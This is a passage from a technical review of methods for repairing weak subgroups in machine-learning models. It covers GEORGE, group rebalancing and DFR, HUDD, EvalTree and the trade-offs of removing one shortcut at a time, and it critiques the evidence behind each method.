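4. If there are two numbers per image, it also splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that is better separated than before and not too small. This helps it catch rare groups.
5. It trains a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version that does best on its worst validation cluster.

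On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.3% to 76.2%. On handwritten digits, with most of the 8s removed from training, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 93.9% to 95.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 96.8%. The gap between the two methods was far larger on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities and only 6% of the blond people are men. GEORGE raised the worst group's accuracy there from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3%. Averaged over four datasets, GEORGE cut the worst group's error rate by 22%, and group DRO with the true labels cut it by 51%.

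The fourth dataset, of skin lesions, showed no gain. Nearly half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify, and GEORGE separated these from the rest almost perfectly. But even with the true group labels, group DRO did not noticeably improve performance on the images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder to classify. GEORGE also lowered the overall score on this dataset from 0.957 to 0.927 (on a scale where 1 is perfect).

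The CelebA result depended heavily on the clusters. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its members. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from a network pretrained on a huge image collection, the share rose to 93% and the worst group's accuracy rose to 87.3%, almost as good as with the true labels. GEORGE wouldn't have selected these embeddings automatically, because their silhouette score was lower. They also did worse on the other three datasets.

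The number of clusters also affects accuracy on the worst group. On the digits, five clusters per class gave 96.3%, while 100 clusters gave 90.8%, lower than ordinary training.

GEORGE's two largest gains, on Waterbirds and CelebA, are weaker evidence for grouping than they seem. On both datasets, the program reduced each image to one number, its position relative to the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this roughly amounts to picking the images that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. The images in such a cluster may have nothing else in common. The robust training on these datasets also penalized large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as ordinary training did, which may explain some of the gain.

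A better comparison is group DRO with random groups inside each class, which used the same strong penalty. On CelebA, GEORGE with its default clusters did worse than even this baseline. Unlike in the table above, random groups can help in practice, because drawing them within each class still makes training put more weight on the weaker class.

### Rebalancing the training data

A simpler repair is to give every group the same total weight, or to discard examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. In the example with a single model weight θ, weighting the groups equally gives θ = 0.5, the same answer as group DRO.

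Equal weighting and group DRO give different results when one group is harder. Suppose the rare group has an extra loss of 0.2 that no training can remove. Equal weighting still gives θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 for the common group and 0.45 for the rare one. Group DRO moves θ to 0.6, where both losses are 0.36, so the rare group does better and the common group does worse. If the extra loss were much larger, group DRO would remove most of the common group's accuracy for a small gain in the rare group.

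*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) counts simple balancing among the strong baselines. It also compares group DRO with *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), a method close to balancing that keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on data balanced between the groups. DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on five of six image benchmarks, for example 92.2% against 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.9% against 87.6% on CelebA. A team with reliable groups should therefore probably try balancing first, since it is easier to run and has fewer settings to get wrong.

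The success of group balancing is an argument against elaborate training, but balancing still requires knowing the groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of groups matters by applying the same DFR-based repair to slices from three discovery methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was similar for all three, at 89% to 90%. On CelebA, it was 88.2% with slices from their own method, GH-ESD, 82.7% with Domino's and 60.0% with FACTS's. Domino and FACTS had the same precision@10 on CelebA, 0.90, so the usual benchmark score for slices was a poor guide to their usefulness for repair.

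They also repaired an object detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Further training on all bicycle images raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to the images that matched the description raised it to 33.6. This is a large difference, but a comparison that gave extra weight to *any* difficult bicycle images would better show how much the description contributed.

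### Finding more examples of a weak group

Neither weighting nor balancing can help a group that has no training examples. Alavi trained a network on 8,000 photos of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The chance that all four cues mismatch is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, so the training set probably contained no such photo. Group DRO reached 34.4% accuracy on the worst group, and DFR reached 43.6%. When Alavi edited the training photos so that all four cues varied at random, the network reached 70.9%, close to the maximum of about 73% achievable from the animals alone.

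Safety engineers often have many new images but too little time to label them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes HUDD, a program that uses clusters of errors to choose which images to label. For each test image the network got wrong, HUDD computes a heatmap of the parts that most influenced the result, which in a photo of an eye might be the pupil and part of the eyelid. It clusters the errors by the distance between their heatmaps, and engineers look at a few images from each cluster to work out what makes them unsafe.

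Next, HUDD assigns new, unlabelled images to the clusters and selects only those close enough to a cluster's members. Engineers then label the selected images and retrain the network (*HUDD*, 2022). Suppose 3% of the new images show a nearly closed eye. Labelling 300 images at random would yield about nine such images. If half of the images near the relevant cluster show a nearly closed eye, labelling 300 images from that group would yield about 150.

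Engineers can also learn from the clusters that retraining is the wrong repair. For borderline cases, they might decide to add a camera at a different angle instead. The clusters also help engineers document which unsafe conditions they found and what they did about each. This is useful under ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that stresses reducing the unsafe portion of the possible inputs.

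Comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of neurons. HUDD's successor, described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), instead clusters features from a separate pretrained network, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the network under repair. This is more convenient, but HUDD's heatmaps reflect what influenced the wrong result. With either program, a team should compare the clusters with a rule that takes less work, such as labelling the images about which the network is least confident.

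### EvalTree: training data for a language model's weak skills

A developer can often have one language model write training data for another, but must then decide what data to ask for. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark to find a model's weak skills. A language model first describes the skill each question requires, without mentioning the question's content. The program embeds these descriptions and repeatedly splits them with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters at each split, until every branch ends in a single question. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

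EvalTree starts at the top of its tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold. With a threshold of 40%, 13 right answers out of 50 would count as weak at the 5% level, because a model with 40% accuracy would get 13 or fewer right only 2.8% of the time. Five out of 20 is slightly less accurate but wouldn't count, because that model would get 5 or fewer right 12.6% of the time. EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it keeps going down, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra. It doesn't correct for the number of tests it runs.

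The researchers then compared targeted and untargeted training data, using GPT-4o mini to generate 128 examples for each strategy. The untargeted prompt covered general mathematical reasoning, while each targeted prompt covered one of nine weak skills that EvalTree had identified in Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH, the targeted data improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as the untargeted data. Targeted data also did best on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, in a test with a different model and five weak skills.

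Targeted prompts might do better just because nine specific requests produce more varied questions than one general request. The study partly controls for this, since two other methods of finding weaknesses, TextDiff and QualEval, supplied the same number of skills and their data helped less. But EvalTree's descriptions were also more specific than theirs. A comparison with data for nine skills drawn at random from the same tree would show whether it matters that the skills are weak.

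The ratio of 2.5 is also uncertain. The error bars cover variation across five training runs but not the choice of test questions, and a single accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 questions has a margin of about 3 points either way. GPT-4o mini wrote both the training questions and the answers, and its accuracy on trigonometric geometry in MATH is only 49.1%, so some of the training answers in a model's weakest areas were probably wrong. Using a stronger model to write the training data might increase the benefit of targeting.

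### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The main objection to repairing one weakness at a time is that it can make another worse, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They studied *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in the training data without being part of the task. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car on a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training images. Many methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced the model's reliance on one of these cues but increased its reliance on the other.

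Alavi explains this effect with a linear model. Each cue adds points when it matches the label and subtracts them when it doesn't, and the prediction is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself is worth 2 points, the background 4 and the object 3. Retraining on images with random backgrounds removes the background's points.

| Group | Share of training images | All cues | Without background | Without background or object |
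| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues match | 90.25% | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the background mismatches | 4.75% | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the object mismatches | 4.75% | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Both cues mismatch | 0.25% | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Before the repair, the model fails only when the background and the object both mismatch the car, an error rate of 0.25%. Once it stops using the background, it fails whenever the object mismatches, and the error rate rises to 5%. A matching background used to outweigh a misleading object, but the car alone can't. The added failures are new, unlike the masked failures in agents.

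An engineer who tracked only the worst group would miss this, because its accuracy is zero before and after. Li and colleagues therefore measure the loss of accuracy separately for a mismatched background, a mismatched object and both. Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the worst group's accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

The same pattern appeared in bird photos with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photos with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. This partial repair was well worth making because the loss was small. Removing both shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%. The loss was much larger in another test with eight artificial shortcuts, where removing four lowered accuracy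 by 42 points on groups in which only the other four were misleading.

Li and colleagues' remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, corrects each shortcut separately. For each known kind of shortcut, the method edits training images to change that cue, for example by swapping the background, and trains a separate last layer on them. Another part of the network estimates which kind of change a new image shows, and the method uses that estimate to combine the last layers' predictions. Users have to know the kinds of shortcut in advance, but they don't have to label which images contain them.

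Shortcuts are hard to identify in advance. Researchers had used the ImageNet dataset for years before Li and colleagues discovered that many of its photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on unknown ones, and that researchers rarely compare the remedies with one another. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a later method for handling several shortcuts at once, acknowledges that the effect of their interactions is still unknown. Alavi's formula partly describes this effect, but only for a simplified model.

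### Targeted and random edits at the same budget

Alavi's repair program, PEEL, tries edits from a library, such as a new background, on the training images and measures how much each one changes the model's output. It keeps the edits with a clear effect, discards any that damage the object, and retrains the model on the edited images. On the bird photos with two shortcuts, PEEL reached 98.2% accuracy on the worst group. Using the same number of edits chosen at random from the library gave 76.3%, and ordinary training gave 66.5%.

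Some of this difference probably comes from PEEL discarding bad edits. The library includes an edit that pastes in a bird of the other class but keeps the old label, and the random draws may well have included it. PEEL reached only 85.6% without its check for such edits. A random choice among the valid edits would be a fairer comparison.

PEEL's results also depend on having exact edits, which are available here because the researchers composed the images from separate parts. When a version of the program had to generate its own edits, the worst group's accuracy on the same photos was 78.9%. Across the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

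In one language task, targeting worked less well than using every kind of example equally. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it was tested on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts. It scored 59.0% after ordinary training, 62.3% to 62.8% when PEEL or either of two related methods chose among 12 kinds of rewritten sentences, and 64.7% with all 12 kinds used equally. A team can use all 12 kinds, but a developer writing 128 examples for a mathematics model has to leave out most topics.
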